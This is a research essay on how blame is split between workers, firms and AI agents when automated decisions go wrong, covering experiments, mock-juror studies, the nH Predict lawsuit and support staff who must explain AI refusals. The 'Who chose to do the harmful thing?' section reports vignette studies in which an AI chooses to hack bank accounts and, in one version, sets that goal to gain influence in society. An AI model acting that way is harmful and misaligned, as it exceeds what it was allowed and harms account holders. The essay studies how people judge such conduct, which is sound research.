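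The explanation seems plausible to me only in firms where the label "AI employee" means something, because a manager who has never seen an agent on an org chart can treat the label as marketing.

Wiles explained the mechanism to HCAMag using a spreadsheet as an example. Someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but if the firm started calling the spreadsheet Steve, that person might believe Steve had made it. One manager told the researchers that colleagues ask why "Kevin", their firm's AI agent, got something wrong.

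According to Rogelberg, Kropp objects that nobody can hire, fire or review an AI, so some human has to be responsible for the process. Wiles and colleagues call the difference between who seems responsible and whom the firm can hold responsible an "accountability wedge". The wedge could hurt the manager when a decision is reversed. A manager who thought of the refusals as Kevin's work may have checked them less carefully, and the firm will still want an explanation from a person.

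Managers were not good at catching errors, however the work was described. Those who thought they were checking an AI tool's work had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, and they found about 41% of the errors. A firm that relies on this kind of review can expect many of an agent's mistakes to get through, whatever it calls the agent.

### Who chose to do the harmful thing?

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* varied how much the AI decided for itself, which neither of these teams did. It reports five experiments with British and American participants. In the basic story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so both could receive a high score.

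In an experiment with 159 participants, people gave more blame to whichever party chose the harmful method, the user or the AI. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose hacking, the AI received 74 and the user 50. The scores were almost the same, at 73 and 49, when the AI also set the goal itself because it wanted more influence in society.

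A bank's refund agent can fit either pattern. If the bank wrote a rule to refuse every claim without a police report, and the agent applied it, the bank's staff resemble the user who ordered the hacking. If the bank only asked the agent to reduce fraud losses, and the agent decided which claims to refuse, people would probably blame the agent more. The comparison is loose, since refusing a refund is not a crime, but it suggests that blame depends on how specific the firm's instructions were.

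The researchers then swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. A human who chose to hack after the AI had only asked for money received 94 points of blame, 20 more than the AI received for the same choice. A human who carried out an explicit order to hack received 87, compared with 47 for an AI that did the same. People seem to excuse a machine, but not a person, for obeying orders. As in Nyilasy and colleagues' study, the same conduct counted more heavily against the human.

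Two further experiments, with 160 people recruited for each, added more parties. In one, the AI's developer had either ignored safety tests that revealed the danger or run no safety tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause, despite its distance from the hacking. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

In the other, the researchers divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Where the AI had chosen the method, this more detailed description reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, while the model received 70 and the tool 79. A worker involved in a reversal may therefore benefit if the investigation describes every step of the workflow, rather than recording only that "the system" refused and a named reviewer approved.

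A reviewer, however, comes near the end of the chain of events that the user starts. Earlier research summarised in the paper found that people tend to pick the cause closest to the harm. None of the five experiments included someone who approved the AI's plan before it went ahead, so they probably understate how much blame a reviewer would get.

### A drone and a single button

In the preregistered experiment in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos instead of reading a story. Whenever the drone got into trouble, for example in bad weather, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out unsafe actions, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. In the last video every action led to a crash, so everyone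 experienced at least one failure.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference, so having even a small but real choice seems to be enough for people to feel responsible. Participants with one option did not compensate by holding the developer more responsible.

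The group with one option also made the best decisions, and the other groups did not differ from each other. Designers of such systems therefore face a trade-off, because supervisors felt least responsible in the safest version. Participants with one option could still reject it, but they did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, since rejecting the action could not save the drone, and they warn that people in this position can become scapegoats.

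A claims reviewer can click "approve" or "reject", but if every rejection requires a written justification and puts the reviewer behind a daily target, approval may be the only practical option. The reviewer might then feel little responsibility for the decision, while colleagues who later read the file think the reviewer chose freely.

### Why the results differ

The clearest conflict is between the lending-team and org-chart experiments, and it arises mostly because the researchers compared different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one. The main result from Wiles and colleagues compares an AI that the firm calls an employee with the same AI described as a tool. An AI teammate can make the human look more responsible than a human teammate would, even if calling the AI an employee rather than a tool reduces that responsibility somewhat.

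The org-chart experiment included a human employee, which allows a rough check. Across all 813 managers, the manager's own share was about 57 points with the AI employee and 56 with the human employee, a much smaller difference than the roughly 10 points in the lending-team vignettes. Even in firms with agents on the chart, managers gave themselves more points than they gave the AI.

How researchers measure blame also matters. The lending-team experiment used a single slider between the human and the AI, so every point taken from the AI went to the human, and participants could not blame the bank for choosing the AI. The bank-hacking and drone experiments used separate ratings, so total blame could rise or fall. Managers in the org-chart experiment could blame the firm's leadership, but those who thought they were reviewing an AI tool's work at firms without agents on the chart gave leadership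 only about 4 points out of 100.

An AI partner apparently increases the blame people assign to the human, whether they are judging themselves or someone else, though they blame themselves less. In the "Jo" experiment, participants gave Jo 64 points of blame when Jo was paired with an AI, and gave themselves 56 when they were. The AI raised the human's share by about 10 points in both cases. Whether people are judging themselves or someone else therefore cannot explain why managers in some firms shifted accountability to the AI.

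Doing a real task may be part of the explanation. Nobody in the lending-team experiments had processed a loan, so they could accept 56 points of imaginary responsibility without consequence. The managers had just spent 20 minutes reviewing documents and knew how carefully they had done it, and the drone supervisors had watched a crash follow from their own choice. People may be less willing to blame themselves when they have real work or choices to defend, though no experiment here directly compared reading a story with doing a task.

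Autonomy will probably matter most in the future. The lending-team stories described the AI only as "an AI system", so readers had to imagine what it was allowed to do. If they pictured a scoring program, they had good reason to blame the human. The bank-hacking experiments suggest that people assign blame differently once the AI visibly chooses how to act. Older research is also mixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* cites studies in which people blamed driverless cars more than human drivers, a farming study in which they blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision, and a healthcare study that found little difference.

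People probably blame a human more than an AI for the same conduct, but this tendency seems to weaken when the AI made the decisive choice or when the employer treats the AI as a colleague. Both conditions are becoming more common at work.

### What managers and workers say in surveys

Surveys ask who is to blame for AI failures in general, not for a particular mistake, and the answers vary widely. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study that found managers were split. Managers say it is unclear who should answer for failures as companies give AI systems more autonomy. *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) found similar disagreement across several studies, with answers including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

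Workers are also unsure whom to blame. Startups Magazine reported on a survey by Asana, a company that sells work-management software, in which 39% said that nobody was responsible when an AI agent failed or that they did not know who was. Another 20% blamed the end user, 18% the IT team and 9% the agent's creator. Asana has a commercial interest in the topic, but the uncertainty is believable because only 10% of organisations had a clear ethical framework for agents.

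These answers are hard to compare with the experimental results. A worker who says "I don't know" in a survey may still blame the reviewer after reading a file with the reviewer's name in it. When workers are unsure beforehand who is responsible, a firm also has more freedom to decide afterwards who was at fault.

### From a slider to a disciplinary hearing

Vignettes measure responsibility on a slider, but an employer has to decide whether or not to discipline someone. Suppose a manager reading the £600 refund file gave the reviewer 64 points of responsibility because the refusal came from an AI agent, and would have given 54 if it had come from a colleague. If the manager warns anyone who seems mostly at fault, the reviewer gets a warning in both cases. If the threshold is 60 points, the reviewer gets a warning only when the refusal came from the AI. The vignettes can measure the 10-point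 difference, but they can't show where employers set the threshold.

Participants also had no stake in the answer. A real manager may have chosen the agent, set the reviewer's daily target or promised the board savings, and blaming the reviewer shields those decisions from criticism. And someone who accepts more than half of the blame in an online study might argue hard against a written warning that could affect their pay. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said about responsibility, not whether those people would accept a sanction, apologise or report the error.

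Participants were also told, as settled facts, things that people in a workplace dispute, namely that the team was at fault and that nothing pointed to either member. In an actual case, someone has to reconstruct what the agent did, what the reviewer saw and how long the reviewer had. Mock-juror experiments are closer to formal consequences, but jurors hear both sides and have no working relationship with the defendant. Lee and colleagues' interviews are closer to daily work, since they found people who still had to answer for outcomes after an AI had taken over part or all of the decision.

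Personnel files would be better evidence. A researcher could compare similar errors at the same firm, some that began with an AI agent's recommendation and some with a colleague's, and count the warnings, lost bonuses and dismissals that followed. But firms have little reason to let researchers see these files, and employees who settle a dispute often agree to keep quiet about it.

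## Is a reviewer safer following the agent or overruling it?

A reviewer can err by approving a refusal that the ombudsman later overturns, or by overruling a correct refusal, so that the bank pays a claim it didn't owe. Researchers rarely see personnel files, so the closest evidence on which mistake is worse for the reviewer's job comes from mock malpractice trials, an experiment with real money, and an American lawsuit over an insurer's software. This evidence mostly suggests that people judge someone more harshly for overruling a correct AI than for following a wrong one.

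### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in a malpractice case. Of these, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, and 682 read about one who had missed a cancer.

Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random. One version had no AI. In the other four, an AI had either missed the abnormality too or correctly flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. If the AI had missed the abnormality, they learned that 1% of the scans it clears contain one. If it had flagged the abnormality, they learned that half of its flags are false alarms.

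Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient:

| What the jurors read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
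| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overruled a correct AI flag, the share siding with the patient rose by about 17 points in the brain bleed case and 14 in the cancer case. Agreeing with a wrong AI gave the radiologist little protection, lowering the share by 6 points in the brain bleed case, which could easily be chance, and by 2 in the cancer case.

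Bernstein calls the extra blame an "AI penalty". He told Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, that people often assume AI "is magic and gets everything perfect", and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts AI once they know it makes errors. The false-alarm figure removed the whole penalty in the brain bleed case but less than half of it in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen one illness as more severe than the other.

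The 1% figure probably also helped because a bleed missed by an AI that rarely misses anything was probably hard to see. A claims reviewer could use either argument, but only if the firm has measured its agent's error rates and is willing to disclose them.

### Reading the scan twice

The same team tested a change of workflow in 2026, with 282 participants. In the study's scenario, a 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctors want to give a drug that would worsen any bleeding in the brain, so they order a scan first. The AI flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed, and the drug causes irreversible brain damage.

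In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after seeing the AI's result and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read it twice. The 52.9% is close to the 56.3% that the earlier study found when no AI was involved.

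The study did not examine why the second reading helped. Jurors may have thought the radiologist had formed an opinion and then reconsidered it, rather than ignored a warning. A claims reviewer could do something similar by recording a decision before the agent's recommendation appears, but a reviewer with 42 seconds per case doesn't have time for this.

Recording a decision before seeing the agent's could also backfire. Suppose the reviewer first writes "pay", then sees the agent's refusal and changes their mind. If the ombudsman later orders the bank to pay, the file will show that the reviewer had the right answer and gave it up. Neither juror study tested this situation.

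The penalty for disagreeing with AI can also affect people who never go to court. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that radiologists have good reason to go along with AI because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then have follow-up tests, which bring anxiety and discomfort, and health care becomes more expensive for everyone.

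### Does it matter what the AI recommends?

A radiologist who ignores a flag is ignoring a warning, but in many office decisions the AI proposes one course of action and the human may prefer another. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this kind of case on 2,000 US adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the test with 1,202 US adults and added 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

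Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a physician accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans rated physicians who accepted the recommendation 5.45 on average and those who rejected it 4.74. German physicians' average ratings were 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, whether the physician accepted or rejected it made no significant difference to the ratings in any of the three groups.

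The physician who rejected the standard dose went against normal practice as well as the AI, so part of the lower rating would probably have appeared without any AI. Similarly, a reviewer who overrules an agent that applies a bank's usual policy goes against both the agent and the policy. Overruling an unusual refusal should be safer. The differences in ratings were also modest. Even the physicians who rejected standard advice scored above the middle of the scale, so the average participant did not think them unreasonable.

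### Paying to punish people who ignored advice

Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, made participants pay to punish someone, whereas giving a rating is free. They first had 60 people choose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some had read advice from another person or from the AI model GPT-4 urging one choice or the other.

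A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 to punish a given decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. The researchers converted points into money at £4 per 100 and carried out the punishments chosen by a random tenth of the evaluators.

Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.33 when the person had followed an AI's selfish advice, and 6.03 when the person had ignored an AI's generous advice. The figures for human advice were almost the same (4.35 and 6.21). Evaluators even punished generous people slightly more for ignoring an AI's selfish advice (2.21) than for following its generous advice (1.74).

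Bad advice excused people a little, and it made no difference to the punishment whether the advice came from a person or a machine. Evaluators rated people who followed an AI as slightly more responsible than people who followed a human, but only by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the lending-team experiments, having an AI partner also made the human look more responsible. Leib and colleagues suggest that the gap may have been too small for evaluators to spend money on, or that evaluators focused less on the adviser because they could punish only the decision-maker.

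This experiment matches a reviewer's job less closely than the juror studies do. Keeping the money is a moral choice rather than an honest mistake, and a reviewer who overrules an agent usually does so to help the customer.

### When does overruling pay?

We can write the reviewer's incentive as a short calculation. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the agent is wrong, F the penalty for following the agent when it is wrong, and O the penalty for overruling it when it is right. A penalty can be anything the reviewer wants to avoid, such as a warning, a lost bonus or an awkward meeting.

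- Following the agent goes badly with probability p, so its expected penalty is p × F.
- Overruling the agent goes badly with probability 1 − p, so its expected penalty is (1 − p) × O.

Overruling is safer when (1 − p) × O is less than p × F, or equivalently when p > O / (O + F).

If the two penalties are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the reviewer overrules whenever the agent is more likely wrong than right. The firm would want this if both mistakes were equally bad for it. If the reviewer's penalty for wrongly overruling is instead three times the penalty for wrongly following (O = 3 and F = 1), the threshold rises to 75%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 60% chance that a refusal is wrong then faces an expected penalty of 0.6 for approving it and 1.2 for overruling it, so they will approve it even though they believe it is probably wrong.

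The values 3 and 1 are invented, but the experiments allow a rough check. If we use the share of jurors who sided with the patient as the penalty, O is 72.9 and F is 50 in the brain bleed case, which gives a threshold of 59%. The cancer case gives 55%, and the punishment experiment gives 58% for AI advice. These estimates are crude because the chance of losing a case is not the same as the size of the loss, and a radiologist's false alarm does a different kind of harm from a missed bleed. They still suggest that public opinion alone gives reviewers only a moderate push to follow the agent.

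Telling jurors the error rates reduced the blame for both mistakes in the brain bleed case, so the threshold stays at 59%. Publishing error rates would protect reviewers who make mistakes, but on these numbers it would not make them much more willing to disagree with the agent.

Office routines can raise the threshold much further, because overruling often takes extra work, such as a written justification, even when the reviewer turns out to be right. If that work is as unpleasant as half a unit of penalty, the threshold in the 3-to-1 case rises from 75% to 87.5%. If it is as unpleasant as a full unit, the reviewer is never better off overruling, however likely the agent is to be wrong.

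The firm may also fail to discover that a reviewer approved a wrong refusal. Its records show every override, but it learns of a wrong refusal only if the customer complains. Suppose the penalties for wrongly following and wrongly overruling the agent are equal, and the firm catches every wrong override but only one in ten wrong refusals. The expected penalty for following a wrong agent then falls to a tenth, and overruling is safer only when the chance that the agent is wrong exceeds 91%, up from 50%.

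The calculation leaves out conscience. Many reviewers will overrule a decision they think is wrong because they care about the customer, and some have professional duties that matter more to them than a daily target. But firms shouldn't count on reviewers to act against their own interest every day. Firms can also change the incentives, for instance by punishing careless approvals as severely as careless overrides.

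### Why a low override rate says little about accuracy

The calculation shows why a 1% overrule rate doesn't mean that the agent is right 99% of the time.

Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 refusals, and the reviewer gives 900 of them a 5% chance of being wrong and the other 100 a 60% chance. If those estimates are accurate, about 105 refusals are wrong, 45 in the larger group and 60 in the smaller one. A reviewer who faces equal penalties for wrongly following and wrongly overruling the agent overrules the 100 doubtful refusals, so the override rate is 10%. If the penalty for wrongly overruling is three times as large, the reviewer overrules none of them.

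The agent made the same 105 errors in both cases, and only the firm's treatment of the reviewer changed. An override rate near zero could mean that the agent is excellent, that the reviewer is frightened, or that the reviewer has no time to read the file. Laws that require a human to review automated decisions have the same problem, because a reviewer who would be penalized for disagreeing will still satisfy the requirement on paper.

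A low override rate can also hurt the reviewer later. After a reversal, a manager may ask why someone who was supposed to catch errors approved everything, even if that manager was pleased at the time with how quickly the cases moved.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). Lokken's estate is now the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit filed in November 2023 against UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company.

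The lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. It isn't an agent in the sense used here, because it doesn't take steps on its own, but the plaintiffs say its predictions in effect became decisions.

They allege that about 90% of the resulting denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that the company knew only about 0.2% of patients would appeal. The patients had Medicare Advantage, a privately run form of US public insurance for older people.

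Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites naviHealth documents that the news site STAT reported on in 2023. They set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, whatever the patient's doctor had said. One percent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so the target presumably applied to averages across many patients.

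If this is accurate, the case managers had an extreme version of the reviewer's incentive. Keeping a patient in care longer than predicted counted against them every time, while ending care too early could count against them only if the patient appealed, and almost nobody did. Even with equal penalties, an appeal rate of 0.2% would put the threshold at 99.8%, assuming the company learned of a wrong denial only through an appeal.

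UnitedHealth rejects this account. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) reports that the company has said nH Predict served only as a guide and human reviewers made every coverage decision. In court, the company called the idea that the tool decides coverage a "faulty premise". UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies any liability.

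The company says its case managers weighed each case and made the decisions, while the plaintiffs say they had little real choice. Killoran and Park argue that investigators should treat complaints such as "the system wouldn't let me do otherwise" as evidence about how an organisation works, and not dismiss them as excuses. If the case managers did say such things, investigators would want to know what happened to those who departed from the prediction.

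The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota threw out several of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether the company honored its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents. The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers performance evaluations, pay and discipline for the staff who recommended how long care should last, going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019, so the plaintiffs can compare how it treated these staff before and after.

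The order also covers the company's internal AI Review Board and the identities of the people who developed the tool. Elkins refused some requests, including those for the tool's source code and the disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees. The company told the court that thousands of employees are involved in ending patients' coverage. It later asked for an extra month to produce the documents because some records went back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

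Elkins also cited a US Senate report of October 2024, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show how many of the extra denials were wrong, because the company could have been paying for unnecessary care before 2019.

No court has yet decided whether the tool made the decisions or whether the denials broke the contract. On 1 September 2026 Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence, the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would in effect change a rate approved by a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts and required both sides to propose new dates for the later steps. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial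 Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for the case to be treated as a class action and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027, but both dates may now change.

### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

Social media posts and some news reports describe nH Predict as having a 90% error rate. The figure comes from the complaint and covers only the denials that patients appealed.

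Suppose the tool leads to 10,000 denials. If 0.2% of patients appeal, there are 20 appeals, and if 90% succeed, there are 18 reversals. These 18 are the only denials known to be wrong, and nobody has checked the 9,980 that weren't appealed. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all the unchecked denials were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong. The reversal rate alone doesn't show where in this range the error rate falls.

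This is selection bias, because the denials that people appealed differ from the ones they didn't. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a supportive doctor or a relative who can deal with the paperwork. A strong case makes a reversal more likely, so the 90% probably overstates the error rate for all denials. But a helpful relative has little to do with whether the denial was right, and many patients who never appealed may have been too ill to try, so their denials could have been just as wrong.

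A reversal doesn't always prove that the original decision was wrong. The patient may have sent in new medical records, or the appeal body may have applied a more generous standard. The insurer may have paid because fighting the appeal would have cost more.

Industry-wide figures make the 90% look less unusual. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of care in 2023, Potter reports. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. These figures cover many kinds of care and many ways of deciding, so high reversal rates on appeal are common with or without nH Predict. They also set a higher minimum for the share of denials that were wrong. If the overturned denials were wrong, then so were at least about 9.6% of all denials, or roughly 300,000 in a year.

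The same caution applies to the ombudsman's finding that Monzo had wrongly decided 34% of referred fraud cases, since it leaves out customers who gave up before reaching the ombudsman. Override rates have a similar flaw because they count only cases where a reviewer was willing to disagree. Both figures therefore depend partly on how easy it is to object.

A firm that wants to know its agent's error rate has to check decisions that nobody has challenged. It could pick 400 refusals at random and give them to experienced staff who can't see the agent's answer and face no penalty for disagreeing with it. If they found 80 wrong refusals, the error rate for refusals would be about 20%, give or take 4 percentage points. A similar sample of approved claims would show how often the agent pays when it shouldn't.

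## What falls on support staff who must explain the agent's decision?

Unlike a reviewer, the support worker in the invented bank case usually can't reject the agent's decision. By the time she speaks to the customer, the agent has already refused the £600 refund, and she has to pass on the refusal and answer questions about it. Research on people in her position comes from interviews, a six-year field study at a bank and a large experiment in customer service chats.

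### Sixteen workers and three roles for AI

Lee and colleagues recruited 16 American workers through university mailing lists and workplace flyers. All had regularly used an AI system that made or informed decisions for at least three months. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The management group included two crew members at a chain where software assigned shifts. The researchers picked these fields because they expected AI's position to differ in each.

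The interviews took about 90 minutes each, at the person's workplace. Workers described their day, demonstrated the system and talked about its problems and their ways around them. The researchers then compared who made the decision in each job, who could challenge it, who had to explain it and who suffered when it went wrong. They found three roles for AI:

- **Assistant.** In healthcare, AI flagged abnormalities or suggested diagnoses. Clinicians still decided, and answered for the result.
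- **Arbiter.** In finance, automated underwriting systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff told the customers.
- **Manager.** Software assigned work or made a recommendation that everyone expected staff to follow. A recruiting director explained, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

The arbiter's role is the closest to the support worker's. A 21-year-old banker said of customers who had been refused a loan, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer said the system often returned little more than "no" or "refer with caution". He remembered two friends in very similar situations, one of whom got a loan while the other didn't. He could only tell them that he didn't know why and was sorry.

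The bankers wanted reasons they could give customers, especially what a customer could change to get a different answer. They also wanted to correct the system when it missed something. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed a medical insurance problem or a natural disaster, where they judged from experience that the customer was a better risk than the refusal implied. The system gave them few ways to record this or change the result. Lee and colleagues call such a worker the "explainer-of-record", the person who answers on the institution's behalf for a decision the AI made.

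They call the underlying problem accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers must still answer for a decision after the authority to make it has moved to the AI. The radiologist has both, while the banker has only accountability. The moral crumple zone concerns blame after something has gone wrong, but the asymmetry exists even when the refusal is correct.

The study is small, with only five people in the arbiter role. Each role was studied in a single field, so the researchers can't tell whether the bankers' difficulties came from the AI's position or from banking. Bank staff passed on head-office refusals before AI existed, but the study has no comparison group of staff doing this without AI. The researchers also didn't interview customers or the managers who chose the systems.

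### The German bank where staff made up reasons

*‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) allows a before-and-after comparison. It describes fieldwork at a large German bank between 2019 and 2025, including conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers. The same team presents the study to managers in *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (Harvard Business Review, 2026).

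Before the AI, consultants decided on loans within standard industry rules. They could approve a borderline application at a higher interest rate, and they could explain a refusal because they had made it. In 2017 the bank's management decided to let an AI system make the decisions. Consultants now entered the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". If the answer was no, they got a page of bullet points giving the reasons.

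The page often didn't help consultants explain a decision. One could not see why the system had refused someone with an above-average income and no debts, because it gave only the reason "unstable financial situation". Consultants worried that customers would stop seeing any point in talking to them, so they kept the screen turned away and gave reasons of their own, such as a new income threshold because of inflation, or a bad credit history. "How should the customer know?" one consultant asked. Mayer and colleagues call this practice masking.

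When a consultant blamed a problem in one customer's credit history, the customer replied that he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted there must be an entry he didn't know about. Several customers told the researchers they had sensed the consultants' confusion, and some went to other banks.

A made-up reason could do further damage if the customer wants the decision reversed. A customer who is told the problem is their credit record will spend weeks checking it, while the real reason goes unchallenged. If the case then reaches an ombudsman, the bank's file won't match the customer's account of the conversation, and the consultant will have to explain that too. The researchers didn't follow any appeals, so how often this happens is unknown.

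Masking isn't inevitable. The same team studied a plant-breeding company where a machine had taken over seed sorting. The seed sorters first blamed rejected batches on colour, whether or not that was why the machine had rejected them. But the supply chain managers who received the seeds kept telling them that they couldn't decide where to send a batch based on "colour". The sorters then studied the machine's images, learned which patterns might mean late growth, and began explaining them at weekly meetings. Loan customers applied once or a few times in several years and rarely argued, so the consultants never learned that their explanations were failing. A support worker who takes calls from strangers all day is more like the consultants than the sorters.

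Mayer and colleagues judge explanations mostly by whether clients accept the decision, but clients can accept a wrong decision. One supply chain manager said the sorters' explanations helped the company turn down buyers' requests for refunds. Some of those buyers may well have been at fault. But a support worker who explains a wrong refusal convincingly may talk the customer out of an appeal that would have succeeded.

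### Taking over from an AI agent

The best measurements of handovers come from Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. One author works for Alibaba.

The company randomly chose 302 workers to supervise an AI agent, which handled standard requests while they answered everything else. The other 345 answered all their chats themselves. Monitoring software transferred a chat to the supervisor when the request was too hard for the agent or the customer seemed upset. Supervisors could also step in on their own initiative.

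The researchers compared each of the agent's 11,069 chats with a similar chat that a worker in the other group had handled alone.

| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back about the same issue within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 48% shorter | No clear difference | 0.86 lower |
| Software handed over a hard request | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
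| The worker stepped in early | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3.2 points fewer (borderline significance) | 0.52 lower |
| Software handed over an upset customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |

(Wang and colleagues give the lengths as 64.6% shorter and 19.1%, 9.5% and 40.8% longer. They read these figures straight off a logarithmic model, which is accurate only for small changes, so the table shows converted values.)

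A person had to finish about two-thirds of the agent's chats. When the request was hard, the worker could rescue the chat by spending extra time on it. Workers who took over chats with upset customers sent fewer messages than those who took over hard requests (8.9 on average, against 10.0) and made less effort to find information or suggest solutions, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think these workers were giving up on chats that seemed beyond repair.

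Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid a fixed rate for each of these chats, whether the agent or the worker finished it, so workers earned no more for a long argument than for a chat they never touched. But workers tried harder on hard requests, which paid the same rate, so pay can't be the whole explanation.

The figures for upset customers probably overstate the harm from starting with an agent. Alibaba randomised the workers but not which customers got angry, so the researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, such as the type of customer and worker. A customer who would have been furious with anyone could still be matched with a calm one.

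In the same experiment, workers who supervised the agent switched between chats less often when answering their other customers, and those customers rated them 0.09 points higher. Ratings across all chats did not change significantly. Agents have improved a lot since 2024, so they probably need human help less often now.

Customers who reached a person didn't necessarily get a different answer, because workers followed the same standard procedures as the agent. Workers could be clearer or kinder, but the study doesn't suggest that taking over gave them new power to make exceptions.

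Starting with an AI can have lasting effects even after a person takes over. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to people who were late repaying loans. Human callers who replaced the AI six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap in repayment. But a year later, borrowers the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones.

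### Angry customers, longer shifts and sales pitches

Workers' own accounts mostly fit these results. Of call centre workers surveyed in South Korea, 63.1% had dealt with complaints about their workplace's AI systems (Jae Lee, *S. Korea*, 2026). The article quotes a worker who spent an extra hour after each shift on paperwork from calls. The Communications Workers of America, a US union, surveyed nearly 3,000 call centre members in 2023 with researchers from Cornell and McMaster universities. In a statement that year, the union's Ameenah Salaam argued that new technology adds stress and takes away workers' discretion to respond to customers' needs.

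Unions have a stake in these findings, and neither survey compares similar workplaces with and without AI. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed effects, based on interviews with 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre. AI assistance saved them typing and memorising but added things to learn, rules to follow and psychological strain.

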